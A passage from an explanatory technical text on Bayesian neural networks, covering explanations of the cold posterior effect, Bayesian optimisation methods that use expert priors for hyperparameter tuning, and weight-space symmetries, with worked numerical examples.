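They concluded that the sampler was accurate enough and suspected the prior, partly because of the implausible functions they had drawn from it.

### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues returned to both tasks with their Hamiltonian samples, which take much more computation. On the film reviews they tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood. They also ran Wenzel and colleagues' own code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, well above the roughly 81% in the original paper. The original film-review result is therefore weak evidence for the effect.

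They could reproduce the effect on CIFAR-10, but only with data augmentation, which shows the network randomly flipped and shifted copies of the training images. These are the accuracies they obtained with the original sampler and two kinds of normalisation layer:

| Normalisation | Data augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
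| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Without augmentation, cooling made the predictions worse. Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test and found a small gain in accuracy (87.1% to 87.8%) but no improvement in test loss, a result they called slightly inconclusive. The highest accuracy in the table comes from combining augmentation and cooling, so someone who only wants accurate predictions from this sampler has a reason to set T below 1.

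Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, explain how augmentation produces the effect. Suppose each image has K possible versions. A training step uses one of them at random, so over many steps each version contributes 1/K of its log-likelihood. The sampler therefore targets

p(w) ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ p(yᵢ | version j of xᵢ, w)^(1/K)

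This is a warm posterior for the enlarged dataset, with the likelihood at temperature K. Cooling the likelihood by a factor of K counts each version as a full observation, which is correct only if the network's predictions for the K versions are independent. If all K versions were identical, the K factors would multiply back to the original likelihood and no cooling would be justified. Flipped and shifted photographs fall between these two cases, and the formula doesn't determine how much cooling they justify.

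Undercounting probably doesn't fully explain why cooling helps. Nabarro and colleagues derived a valid likelihood for augmented data by averaging the network's predictions over the versions of each image, and they still found a cold posterior effect. Cooling can also help without augmentation when the test data differ from the training data. When Izmailov and colleagues added heavy noise to handwritten digits, a small network's Hamiltonian samples at T = 1 lost accuracy much faster than an ordinary network, but at T = 1/1,000 they did about as well.

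### Curated labels and small datasets

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, also found no effect on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, and none on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They then produced the effect in three separate ways, including augmentation.

Another way was to curate the labels, following Aitchison's 2020 theory. Suppose a dataset's makers keep an image only if S people independently give it the same label. If each person chooses label y with probability p(y | x, w), then all S choose it with probability p(y | x, w)^S. The likelihood should therefore be raised to the power S, which is equivalent to setting its temperature to T = 1/S. With five labellers, the right temperature would be about 0.2.

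To test this, Noci and colleagues trained a network to act as the labellers. They drew S labels for each image from the network's predicted probabilities and kept the images on which all S labels agreed. The effect appeared, but only when they filtered the test images in the same way. The real datasets also count against the theory, because CIFAR-10 and SVHN are both curated and neither shows the effect without augmentation. Curation can therefore cause a cold posterior effect, but it doesn't seem to have caused this one.

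The third way was to use less data. The likelihood has one factor per training example and the prior enters only once, so a bad prior should do the most damage when the dataset is small. Noci and colleagues trained on random subsets of SVHN with between 4,096 and 32,768 images, without augmentation. The effect grew stronger as the subsets shrank, whereas Aitchison's theory predicts the same best temperature for every size. Noci and colleagues saw the same trend in an artificial problem where the best boundary between two classes is a straight line. Cooling produced a simpler boundary, which suggests that the Gaussian prior gave too much weight to complicated functions.

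Two newer studies are consistent with a role for the prior. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested agents that learn by trial and error, and so start with very little data, on a set of simplified video games called MinAtar. Across five temperatures, they performed clearly better at lower ones. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) analyses a generative model whose behaviour has an exact formula. The model's best temperature is above 1 when the prior is weak and below 1 when it is strong. A Bayesian version of a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce artificial data, showed the same shift.

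Noci and colleagues expect no simple fix because the effect has no single cause. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as an open problem for both priors and inference, and cites earlier work that found it depends on the architecture.

### A likelihood that expects too much label noise

In regression, an analyst sets the noise variance. The standard likelihood for classification has no such setting, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that it expects far more wrong labels than carefully checked datasets contain. They illustrate this with a calculation for one training image and C classes. If every list of class probabilities is equally likely beforehand, then after seeing the label, the expected probability of that label is 2/(C + 1). With 100 classes, that is 2%. Cooling the likelihood changes it to

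(1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T)

which is 50.5% at T = 1/100. A real network's prior doesn't make all lists equally likely, so these figures show the direction of the problem and not its size.

As an alternative to cooling, Kapoor and colleagues changed the model to favour confident predictions on the training images, whichever class was predicted. They did this with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities. With a ResNet-18 on augmented CIFAR-10, the standard likelihood did best at T = 1/1,000. The Dirichlet model had roughly the same accuracy at every temperature, including T = 1.

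Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, found a flaw in this solution. As a prior over weights, the Dirichlet density is unbounded and leads to a posterior that can't be normalised. Kapoor and colleagues had avoided the problem with a Gaussian approximation, which also changes the likelihood. Marek and colleagues instead capped the density, which makes the prior valid, and their results at T = 1 nearly matched those of a cold posterior. An explicit assumption can therefore largely replace the temperature adjustment, though the sampler may need to start from a trained network to remain stable.

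This type of error can occur even when inference is exact. Noci and colleagues cite Adlam, Snoek and Smith, who produced a cold posterior effect by overestimating the noise in Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula.

### Underfitting and approximation errors

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2024) connects these explanations by proving that a cold posterior effect implies underfitting. Cooling the likelihood lowers the average training loss of networks drawn from the posterior, except in the trivial case where the data have no influence. If cooling also lowers the test loss, the cooled posterior does better on both, so the original posterior underfits.

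This is nearly true by definition, because cooling lowers training loss whether or not it is a good idea. But it does show that the effect shouldn't be equated with wrong assumptions in general. In Bayesian linear regression, where the posterior is exact, Zhang shows that a wrong likelihood can also cause overfitting, and the best temperature is then above 1. Zhang finds a weaker effect in larger models, whereas Wenzel and colleagues found a stronger one in larger fully connected networks, so we can't tell from size alone whether cooling will help.

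Poor inference can also cause the effect. Mean-field variational inference usually makes the posterior over weights too narrow, but *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that the resulting predictions can still be too uncertain. In the two-weight network f(x) = uvx from the previous section, mean-field inference ignores the correlation between the weights, which allows u and v to be large together. With the linear approximation, the standard deviation of the output at x = 1 is 0.14 instead of 0.10. A temperature of about 0.5 corrects this, but it makes the approximation worse for anything that depends on the difference between u and v, whose variance was already much too small. A temperature that corrects predictions near the data may therefore make a network overconfident elsewhere.

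### What an unreported temperature hides

Researchers in this debate could test the N(0, 1) prior and the standard likelihood because both were stated. A temperature changes these assumptions without changing the formulas a reader sees.

Zhang's thesis shows how to work out the changed assumptions. Suppose a network gives two classes the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 for some training image, and the likelihood has T = 1/10. The tenth powers are about 0.006 and 0.0001, which no longer add up to 1. This is partly why Wenzel and colleagues objected to cold posteriors. Dividing both numbers by their sum gives a valid likelihood, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and multiplying the prior by the same sum leaves the posterior unchanged. For weights that give 0.99 and 0.01, the sum is 0.90 instead of 0.006. The implied prior therefore favours these more confident weights by a factor of about 147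 for every such image, regardless of its label. This may be a sensible belief about clean data, but the stated prior, N(0, 1), doesn't show it.

Sampling from the stated prior doesn't show how confident a network will be after training. Marek and colleagues varied the scale of a Gaussian prior for a ResNet-20 and found that the scale determined how confident the untrained networks were but barely affected confidence after training, which depended mostly on temperature. With a cold posterior, average confidence could rise from near 10% before training, the lowest possible value for ten classes, to 99% afterwards.

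Some published papers contain hidden temperatures. Wenzel and colleagues traced one paper's temperature of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, to a programming mistake. With 50,000 images, that temperature is equivalent to counting each image about 224 times. Another paper had counted its data five times to allow for data augmentation. In variational inference, putting a small weight on the divergence from the prior has the same effect, and published weights went as low as 1/100,000.

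Researchers can also choose the temperature from the data, and *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) lists several methods for doing so. The temperature is then fitted, like a weight-decay setting tuned on validation data. To identify the assumptions behind a Bayesian network, a reader needs to know its temperature, how the researchers chose it, whether it applies to the prior as well as the likelihood, and what data augmentation they used.

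## How does Bayesian optimisation use beliefs to choose hyperparameters?

Before training a Bayesian network, an engineer has to choose its prior variance and temperature, as well as ordinary hyperparameters such as the learning rate. Bayesian optimisation uses the results of past trials to choose which combination of values (a "setting") to try next:

1. Train the network with a few initial settings, often random ones, and measure the validation error of each.
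2. Fit a surrogate model to these results. This is a cheap probabilistic model of the error, and for any untried setting it gives a predicted error and a standard deviation.
3. Use an acquisition function to turn each prediction into a score, and find the setting with the highest score. This needs no training, so a computer can score thousands of candidates.
4. Train the network with that setting and add the result to the data.
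5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the best setting found.

The surrogate model is usually a Gaussian process, so step 2 needs none of the approximations that Bayesian neural networks need.

### What the surrogate model assumes

Suppose an engineer is tuning the learning rate and the weight decay. The search range is the strongest assumption, because the program never tries anything outside it. The scale matters too. A logarithmic scale suits a learning rate much better than a linear one, because the step from 0.001 to 0.01 is then as big as the step from 0.01 to 0.1.

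The kernel encodes an assumption about how smoothly the error varies. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012) argued in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* that the common squared-exponential kernel, exp(−r²/2) for two settings a scaled distance r apart, produces unrealistically smooth functions. They instead proposed the Matérn 5/2 kernel, whose functions can be differentiated only twice.

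To compute r, the program divides the distance along each hyperparameter by a length scale. If the learning rate's length scale is a factor of ten, the squared-exponential kernel gives the errors at 0.001 and 0.01 a correlation of 0.61. With a length scale ten times longer, the correlation is 0.995, which amounts to believing that the learning rate hardly matters.

The mean function gives the expected error far from any trial, where the data have no influence. Suppose the best error so far is 0.20 and the standard deviation in unexplored regions is 0.05. With a mean of 0.50, those regions have practically no chance of an improvement under the model, so the search stays near earlier trials. If the mean is zero instead, the model predicts an error well below 0.20 in every unexplored region, and the search keeps moving to new ones.

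Most software sets the length scales automatically, choosing the values with the highest evidence, the quantity MacKay used to compare networks. After five trials, though, several values may fit about equally well. Snoek and colleagues therefore drew many values from the posterior over length scales and averaged the acquisition score over them. On a standard test function with two inputs, this worked better than using only the highest-evidence values.

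### Expected improvement

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. Let f\* be the lowest error so far, and suppose the surrogate model predicts that the error f(x) of setting x is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. Trying x improves on the best result by f\* − f(x) if this is positive, and by zero otherwise.

Write f(x) = m + sε, where ε is a standard Gaussian number, and let z = (f\* − m)/s. The improvement is then s(z − ε) when ε is below z. Averaging over ε gives

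EI(x) = s ∫ (z − ε) φ(ε) dε = s (z Φ(z) + φ(z))

where the integral runs from −∞ to z, φ is the standard Gaussian density, and Φ(z) is the probability that ε is below z. The second step works because the integral of εφ(ε) up to z equals −φ(z).

Suppose the best error so far is 0.20 and there are two candidates:

| Setting | Mean | Standard deviation | z | Chance of beating 0.20 | Expected improvement |
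|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1 | 84% | 0.0108 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 42% | 0.0153 |

Setting A will probably beat an error of 0.20, but only by a little. B is more likely to be worse than 0.20, but it has a 12% chance of an error below 0.15, which A has almost no chance of reaching, so the program tries B. If B's error is 0.23, the uncertainty about B nearly vanishes and its score falls to about zero. The program then tries A, unless the result has also changed the prediction for A.

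Other acquisition functions can select a different setting from the same predictions. The probability of improvement, which Kushner used in the 1960s, selects A. The lower confidence bound, m − κs, selects B if κ is above 0.5 and A if it is below. The choice between these functions reflects how much risk the engineer wants to take on an uncertain setting, not beliefs about the error. Snoek and colleagues preferred expected improvement partly because it has no κ to tune.

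They also adapted the method to account for training time and parallel trials. Large networks take longer to train than small ones, so the method fits a second Gaussian process to the training time and divides the expected improvement by the predicted time. If B took twice as long as A, its score per hour would drop below A's. When several machines work in parallel, the program can simulate many possible results for the unfinished trials and average the score over them, so that it doesn't test the same hyperparameters on every machine.

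### From image classifiers to AlphaGo

According to *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), Snoek and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to tune a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They cut the test error by 3% compared with an expert's hand-picked settings, which were the state of the art at the time.

The best-known application is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018) describe in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* how they tuned the part of the program that searches through possible moves. They first tried changing one hyperparameter at a time and playing 1,000 games per value. Even with 400 graphics processors, testing five values for each of six hyperparameters would have taken 8.3 days.

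With Bayesian optimisation, they needed only 50 games per setting. A win rate from 50 games is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points when the players are evenly matched. But the size of this noise is known, so they gave it to the Gaussian process, which could then combine information from neighbouring settings.

In two rounds before the match, tuning the search raised the win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% and 64.4%. Tuning the rule that divides thinking time among moves gave a win rate of 66.5% against a version that spent 30 seconds on every move. The gains were larger for the very fast players that generated training games. One of these gained 300 Elo points, which means winning about 85% of games against its earlier version.

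The best values were often far from those the team had found by hand. The best values were also correlated, so the team could not have found them by changing one hyperparameter at a time, or sometimes even two. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, reports that DeepMind also used Bayesian optimisation for the successor AlphaGo Zero, and that AlphaZero reused the resulting settings.

Both of these successes were reported by people who were using the method. The 2020 black-box optimisation challenge was a fairer test, because the organisers ran every entry on hidden problems without human intervention. Each entry had to tune standard machine-learning models on real datasets in few trials. Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) state their conclusion in the title of their analysis, *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*. The baselines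 were random search and several existing software packages with default settings, so the challenge did not compare Bayesian optimisation with a skilled human. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) notes that entries which combined several optimisers, or learned from earlier problems, tended to beat single optimisers.

Even this contest relied on human knowledge. The organisers gave each program the range and scale (linear or logarithmic) of every hyperparameter (*Solving Black-Box Optimization Challenge via Learning Search Space Partition*, 2020).

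### Many trials, large networks and many hyperparameters

Fitting an exact Gaussian process to n trials takes time proportional to n³, so going from 100 trials to 10,000 multiplies the work by a million. With few trials, the fitting time hardly matters. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (Basu, Alipour and colleagues, 2025) reports that choosing each setting for a language model took about 10 seconds, while training the model took over two hours. For longer searches, some programs use a random forest, an average of many decision trees, as the surrogate model.

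Another remedy is to search locally. TuRBO (Eriksson et al., 2019) fits its model inside a box around the best setting so far. The box grows after a run of successes and shrinks after a run of failures. SPBOpt, an entry in the 2020 challenge, learns how to divide the search space and searches the more promising parts. Local methods rely on the assumption that good settings lie near each other, and they can miss a better region elsewhere.

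Tuning a large network involves few trials, but each takes a long time, so people usually train most settings only partly. Successive halving, which Mallik, Hvarfner and colleagues (2023) describe in *PriorBand*, can start with 27 random settings and train each for 3 passes through the data. The best 9 then get 9 passes, the best 3 get 27, and the best one gets 81. Even if every run starts from scratch, this takes 324 passes, the same as four full training runs.

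Successive halving fails when early results are misleading, for example when a low learning rate improves slowly at first but gives the best result in the end. Hyperband addresses this by repeating the procedure with longer minimum runs, until the last repeat trains every setting in full. Neither method has a surrogate model. BOHB, from 2018, adds one to Hyperband to choose which settings to try.

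Bayesian optimisation also struggles with large numbers of hyperparameters, and the solution turned out to be a better prior. Suppose each hyperparameter runs from 0 to 1. Two random settings are typically about 1 apart with 6 hyperparameters and about 5 apart with 150. Under a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.5, the correlation between their results falls from 0.14 to about 10⁻²². The model can then infer almost nothing about one setting from a trial of another, so the search is little better than guessing.

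The correlation returns to 0.14 if the length scale grows with the square root of the number of hyperparameters, reaching 2.5 here. In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) scaled the prior on the length scales with the dimension. With that one change, the standard method clearly beat specialised ones on several realistic problems. Longer length scales express a belief that each hyperparameter has a modest effect by itself.

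Learning the length scales from data alone can fail at this size. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that the gradient of the evidence vanishes if the fitting starts from length scales that are too short. All the correlations are then practically zero and stay that way when the length scales increase slightly, so the fitting program has no gradient to follow. A prior on the length scales adds a gradient that it can use.

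The benchmark study *BO-Arena* (2026) quotes a 1974 passage in which Močkus called the choice of priors for different classes of functions probably the most important problem in applying the Bayesian approach.

### Beliefs about where the best setting lies

Despite these results, researchers were slow to adopt the method. A survey of papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, found that most of those that tuned hyperparameters did it by hand, and that Bayesian optimisation accounted for less than 7% of tuning efforts. (Papers from 2025 still cite this survey, so the current share is unclear.)

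Souza, Nardi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Bayesian Optimization with a Prior for the Optimum* that the standard method accepts the wrong kind of belief. Many users of the Adam training algorithm know that its best learning rate is usually within a factor of ten of 0.001, but they have no view on how smoothly the error varies with the learning rate or what error they will reach. An engineer can narrow the search range to fit what they know, but then the program can't find the best learning rate if it lies outside that range.

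Their method, BOPrO, lets users state a probability distribution over the location of the best setting. Users can sketch a separate curve for each hyperparameter. For each setting x, BOPrO combines two quantities:

g(x) = P(x) M(x)^(t/β)

P(x) is the user's prior, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. M(x) is the surrogate model's probability that the error is below a threshold taken from the results so far. The exponent grows with the number of trials t, so the data gradually outweigh the prior, and a larger β slows this. Souza and colleagues define a matching quantity b(x) for bad settings and try the setting with the lowest ratio b(x)/g(x).

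They call g(x) a pseudo-posterior because it does not come from Bayes' rule. They report that BOPrO reached the performance of the best existing methods 6.67 times faster on average on artificial problems and 1.49 times faster on a real hardware-design problem.

After many trials, BOPrO behaves like the probability of improvement. With a threshold of 0.20 in the earlier example, it chooses A over B even without a prior. The method therefore limits users to an acquisition function they may not want.

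### πBO: multiplying the score by the prior

Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, found a simpler approach that works with many acquisition functions. They multiply the score by the user's prior π(x), raised to a power that shrinks over time:

score(x) = EI(x) π(x)^(β/n)

Here n is the number of the current trial, and β expresses the user's confidence.

Take the two settings from before, with β = 10 and a prior that favours A ten to one. Suppose the expected improvements stay fixed, which they would not in a real search:

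- At n = 10, the exponent is 1 and A's score is multiplied by 10 relative to B's. The comparison is 0.108 against 0.0153, so the program tries A.
- At n = 100, the exponent is 0.1 and the factor is only 10^0.1 = 1.26. The comparison is 0.0136 against 0.0153, so the program tries B again.

The choice changes after trial 66. At n = 2, by contrast, the factor is 100,000, and the surrogate model has almost no say.

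The prior π affects which settings the program tries, but it isn't part of the surrogate model. Given the same results, the model predicts the same errors whatever π is. An engineer therefore can't find the user's belief in the model's predictions and has to examine π separately. A later method, ColaBO, instead conditions the Gaussian process itself on the belief.

Hvarfner and colleagues prove that a bad prior does no lasting harm. With expected improvement, the worst-case loss after n trials is at most

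(largest value of π / smallest value of π)^(β/n)

times the worst-case loss without the prior. The factor tends to 1 as n grows, but it can be enormous in a short search. Take six hyperparameters, each with a Gaussian prior centred in the middle of its range and a standard deviation of a quarter of the range. The ratio of largest to smallest value is about 163,000. In a search of 50 trials with β = 5, the bound is still about 3.3 at the last trial. The guarantee says little about budgets like this, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

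Hvarfner and colleagues tested πBO on one artificial function and two simulated tuning problems. They measured regret, the gap between the best result found and the best possible one. With a strong or weak prior in roughly the right place, πBO's regret was up to ten times lower than that of ordinary Bayesian optimisation, even though the ordinary method also started from the most probable setting under the prior. With a narrow prior in the worst part of the search space, πBO started badly but reached about the same regret as the ordinary method within 100 trials.

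The πBO experiments on two real image tasks used priors centred on published default settings. On ImageNette, a small image-classification dataset, πBO was better after 4 trials than ordinary Bayesian optimisation after 50, a 12.5-fold speedup. On the other task, outlining nerve cells in microscope images, the speedup was 2.5-fold. Part of this saving comes from earlier work, because the creators of the software had already tuned the defaults. Many engineers have such defaults to start from, but the speedup would be smaller on a new problem without good ones.

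### Expert beliefs with partial training

πBO trains every setting in full, which may be too slow for a large network. PriorBand, the method of Mallik and colleagues, adds the expert's prior to Hyperband. Simply drawing half of the settings from the prior and half at random was never as good as the better of the two pure strategies, so they vary the shares.

In the shortest training runs, half of the new settings come from the prior. Each time the length of the runs triples, the odds in favour of the prior triple too, so in runs 27 times longer its share is 96%. The prior is given less weight in short runs because exploring there takes the least compute, and because the expert's belief is about fully trained networks.

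Once at least one network has finished training, PriorBand can also sample from a third source, a local distribution that makes small random changes to the best setting so far. It then compares how probable the top third of settings are under the prior and under this local distribution, and samples more from whichever makes them more probable. If the good settings lie far from where the expert expected, PriorBand soon draws few settings from the prior.

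Mallik and colleagues ran PriorBand on 12 deep-learning problems with a budget equal to 12 full training runs. With good priors, it did at least as well as Hyperband on every problem. To test bad priors, they centred the prior on the worst of 50,000 random settings, and PriorBand still caught up with Hyperband by the end. Experts are rarely that wrong, but they may be wrong in subtler ways that this test doesn't cover, such as favouring settings that work well on slightly different data.

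### Revising the belief during the search

Engineers often change their minds as results come in. Fehring, Wever and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, let users add a new prior at any time. Their program, DynaBO, multiplies the acquisition score at trial t by a sum over all the priors so far:

Σₘ πₘ(x)^(β/(t − tₘ))

where tₘ is the trial at which the user added prior m. Each prior fades according to its own age.

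Suppose a user gave the ten-to-one prior for A at the start and repeats it at trial 100, with π(A) = 1 and π(B) = 0.1 both times. At trial 110, the sum is 2 for A and 0.91 for B. A's sum is 2.2 times B's, which is enough for the program to try A, whereas the original prior alone would have left B ahead. The ratio is well below 10 because the old prior is now almost flat and adds nearly the same amount to both sums.

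DynaBO also checks each new prior against the data. It draws settings from the prior and from the neighbourhood of the best setting so far, then scores both groups with the surrogate model. If the prior's group scores worse by more than a fixed tolerance, DynaBO rejects the prior. Fehring and colleagues suggest showing the rejection as a warning that users can overrule, since an expert may know something the data do not yet reflect.

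In the tests, priors that pointed to much better regions made the search clearly faster than ordinary Bayesian optimisation or πBO. Priors that pointed only to slightly better settings near the current best, which may be closer to how people behave, helped less, and on one image network, a ResNet, they made the results worse. Deliberately bad priors also slowed the search. The check reduced the damage on every problem except one language model, where it often failed to detect the bad priors. On two other problems, the check was too strict and rejected useful priors, so πBO was ahead until the second prior was introduced.

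These detailed results don't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that DynaBO consistently beats its competitors for all kinds of priors. Like most work in this area, the study used computer-generated priors and no human experts.

### Several objectives at once

An engineer may want a network that is accurate and takes little compute to train, but the best settings for these two objectives usually differ. Basu and colleagues developed PriMO, which accepts a separate prior for each objective. To choose each setting, it combines the objectives with random weights and uses one randomly picked prior. Over many trials, this produces a range of compromises for the engineer to choose from.

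PriMO limits the influence of the priors in two ways. A quarter of the time, it leaves them out. Otherwise, it raises the chosen prior to the power exp(−n²/d), where n counts the trials after the initial phase and d is the number of hyperparameters. With four hyperparameters, the exponent is 0.78 for the first trial, 0.37 for the second and 0.002 for the fifth. In the example with A and B, the prior would change the choice in only the first two trials.

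On eight benchmarks with budgets of 20 full trainings, PriMO ranked first overall. When the priors for both objectives were bad, it started poorly but nearly caught up with the best methods that use no prior. Basu and colleagues also used PriMO to tune the training of OpenCLIP, a model that links images and text. The objectives were model size and the error on two tasks, and the priors were based on their own experience with the model. PriMO found a better range of trade-offs than random search and three strong competitors. Basu and colleagues do not prove that PriMO converges.

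### Beliefs in ordinary language

All these methods require a probability distribution, but many experts would find it easier to write a few sentences. Language models can translate between the two. Some methods also use the language model to propose settings or predict results during the search, but this can be slow and relies on the model's uncertainty estimates, which are often poorly calibrated. Two methods from 2026 use the language model more narrowly and leave the search to a Gaussian process.

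In *LILO* (2026), Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues address problems where the goal itself is hard to write down. An engineer might say that a network is accurate enough but too slow on a phone. After each batch of trials, the language model asks questions and the engineer answers in free text. The language model then reads the answers and judges, for many pairs of results, which one the engineer would prefer. A Gaussian process fits a hidden utility u to these judgements, assuming that

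probability of preferring y to y′ = Φ((u(y) − u(y′)) / (√2 λ))

where λ measures how noisy the judgements are. If two results differ in utility by λ, the better one wins 76% of the time. One sentence from the engineer can settle many comparisons, which is why the method did especially well when feedback was scarce. It beat both language models working alone and earlier methods that learn from explicit comparisons.

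LILO can also use an expert's advice about promising settings, but only to choose the first batch of trials, which would otherwise be random. The language model reads the advice and proposes that batch. LILO never turns the advice into an explicit distribution, so the only way to check how the language model interpreted it is to look at the batch.

*HAPBO* (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, November 2026) introduces a small formal language for beliefs about good settings. The language includes terms for a peak at a certain value, a steady trend, a trade-off between two hyperparameters and a region to avoid. A language model reads a description of the task and anything an expert has written, then fills in a document in this language. People can check the document, which gives each belief a weight, a label for its source and a short reason. An ordinary program then uses fixed formulas to turn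 the document into a function π(x) between 0 and 1, so the same document always gives the same function.

One of their documents covers XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, for predicting software defects. The main belief in it is that the best learning rate is about 0.021 (range 0.01 to 0.1) and the best tree depth is about 8 (range 5 to 13). A second belief is that each tree should use about 60% of the columns. An engineer who disagrees can change a number and rerun the compiler.

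The compiler also computes a trust level α between 0.1 and 0.9 by multiplying the document's overall confidence by a factor for the sources of its beliefs. The XGBoost document has "high" confidence (0.70), and all its beliefs come from the language model's knowledge of the field (0.65), so α = 0.455. In this example, the language model rated its own confidence and also wrote the reasons for its beliefs, and a plausible reason is not evidence that a belief is right.

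During the search, HAPBO multiplies the acquisition score by 1 − α + απ(x). Suppose π is 1 for setting A and 0.1 for setting B. With α = 0.455, A's score stays at 0.0108 and B's is multiplied by 0.59, which reduces it to 0.0091, so the program tries A. With α = 0.325, the value for most documents in the study, the two scores are almost equal.

This multiplier does not shrink during the search. The table compares how strongly three methods favour A over B as the search goes on, assuming β = 10 for πBO, four hyperparameters for PriMO and α = 0.455 for HAPBO. The program tries A if the factor is above 1.42.

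| Trial | πBO | PriMO (when it uses the prior) | HAPBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 | 2.33 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.69 |

Because α is at most 0.9, HAPBO can't reduce any score by more than a factor of 10. Giroux and colleagues prove that, when measurements are exact and the kernel is fixed, even a completely wrong belief worsens the standard bound on regret by at most the same factor.

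On 40 hyperparameter problems covering five types of model, HAPBO had an average regret of 0.0026, compared with 0.0092 for ordinary Bayesian optimisation and 0.0039 for ColaBO. Most of the gain over the ordinary method came from tuning random forests (0.0015 against 0.0243) and neural networks (0.0052 against 0.0119). The two methods were equal on XGBoost, and the ordinary method was slightly better on logistic regression. HAPBO used about 15,000 language-model tokens (pieces of text), counting input and output, once per problem, while LLAMBO, which consults a language model throughout the search, used about 80,000 per trial.

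Good results on public benchmarks could come from a language model having memorised the answers. Giroux and colleagues therefore removed the dataset names from the task descriptions. They also built a new image-classification problem that could not have been in any model's training data, and HAPBO again had the lowest regret.

The source of the belief made a large difference in an experiment that used recorded data from rats to find which point on the brain's surface to stimulate to move a given muscle. A belief from the language model alone gave no improvement over ordinary Bayesian optimisation. When the researchers added one sentence from an expert, the search reached the ordinary method's final result in less than half as many trials.

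When given deliberately wrong beliefs, HAPBO performed worse at first but then recovered better than most competing methods. It can still do worse than ordinary Bayesian optimisation when there are only a few trials. The search also cannot revise the document as results arrive.

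## Can people read what a network has learned from the distribution over its weights?

People can rarely learn much from the posterior of a single weight. In a large network, that posterior often looks almost the same as the prior, even when the network predicts well, because what the network has learned lies in how the weights vary together. The weights attached to the inputs are a partial exception, since with a suitable prior they can show which inputs the network uses.

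### Why a hidden unit has no fixed identity

Many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output. Because of this permutation symmetry, the 16 hidden units of Neal's robot-arm network can be arranged in 16! ways, or about 21 trillion, without changing the function. Some activation functions, such as tanh, also have a sign symmetry, which means that reversing the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. That gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 versions of each arrangement.

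The data can't distinguish between these versions, and neither can a prior that treats all units alike. In the exact posterior, a weight into unit 5 therefore has the same distribution as the corresponding weight into unit 12. With tanh units, its mean is zero. It makes no sense to ask whether unit 5 computes the term 1.3 cos(x₁ + x₂), because for every setting in which it does, there is an equally probable one in which unit 12 does. (In practice a sampler usually stays near one arrangement, so separate runs can disagree about the weights.)

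ReLU units have a rescaling symmetry instead of the sign symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 4 and dividing its outgoing weights by 4 doesn't change the network's output. It can change the density under a Gaussian prior, which is higher when the sum of squared weights is smaller. In the two-weight network f(x) = uvx with uv = 2, the pair (1.41, 1.41) has a sum of squares of 4, while (4, 0.5) has 16.25. Under an N(0, 1) prior on each weight, the second pair has about 1/460 of the density of the first. The prior favours units whose incoming and outgoing weights are of similar size, a property called balancedness.

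### Many hidden units, one slope

Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, use a simple example to show what happens to single weights as a network gets wider. Their network has M hidden units and no nonlinearity:

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_M v_M) x

The network can compute only straight lines through the origin, so it can learn only the slope β, the sum of the products. Every weight has the prior N(0, τ²). Suppose the data determine β exactly.

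Reversing the signs of uₘ and vₘ changes nothing, so every weight has posterior mean 0. The units are interchangeable, so each product uₘvₘ has the same expected value. These M expected values add up to β, so each is β/M, and because the means are zero, this is also the covariance of uₘ and vₘ. The variance of each weight approaches the prior variance as M grows. For β = 2 and τ² = 1, an exact calculation gives:

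| Hidden units M | Variance of each weight | Covariance of uₘ and vₘ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.46 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

(Kobialka and colleagues write that the gap to the prior variance shrinks like 1/M². In this calculation it shrinks like 1/M, which doesn't affect the argument.)

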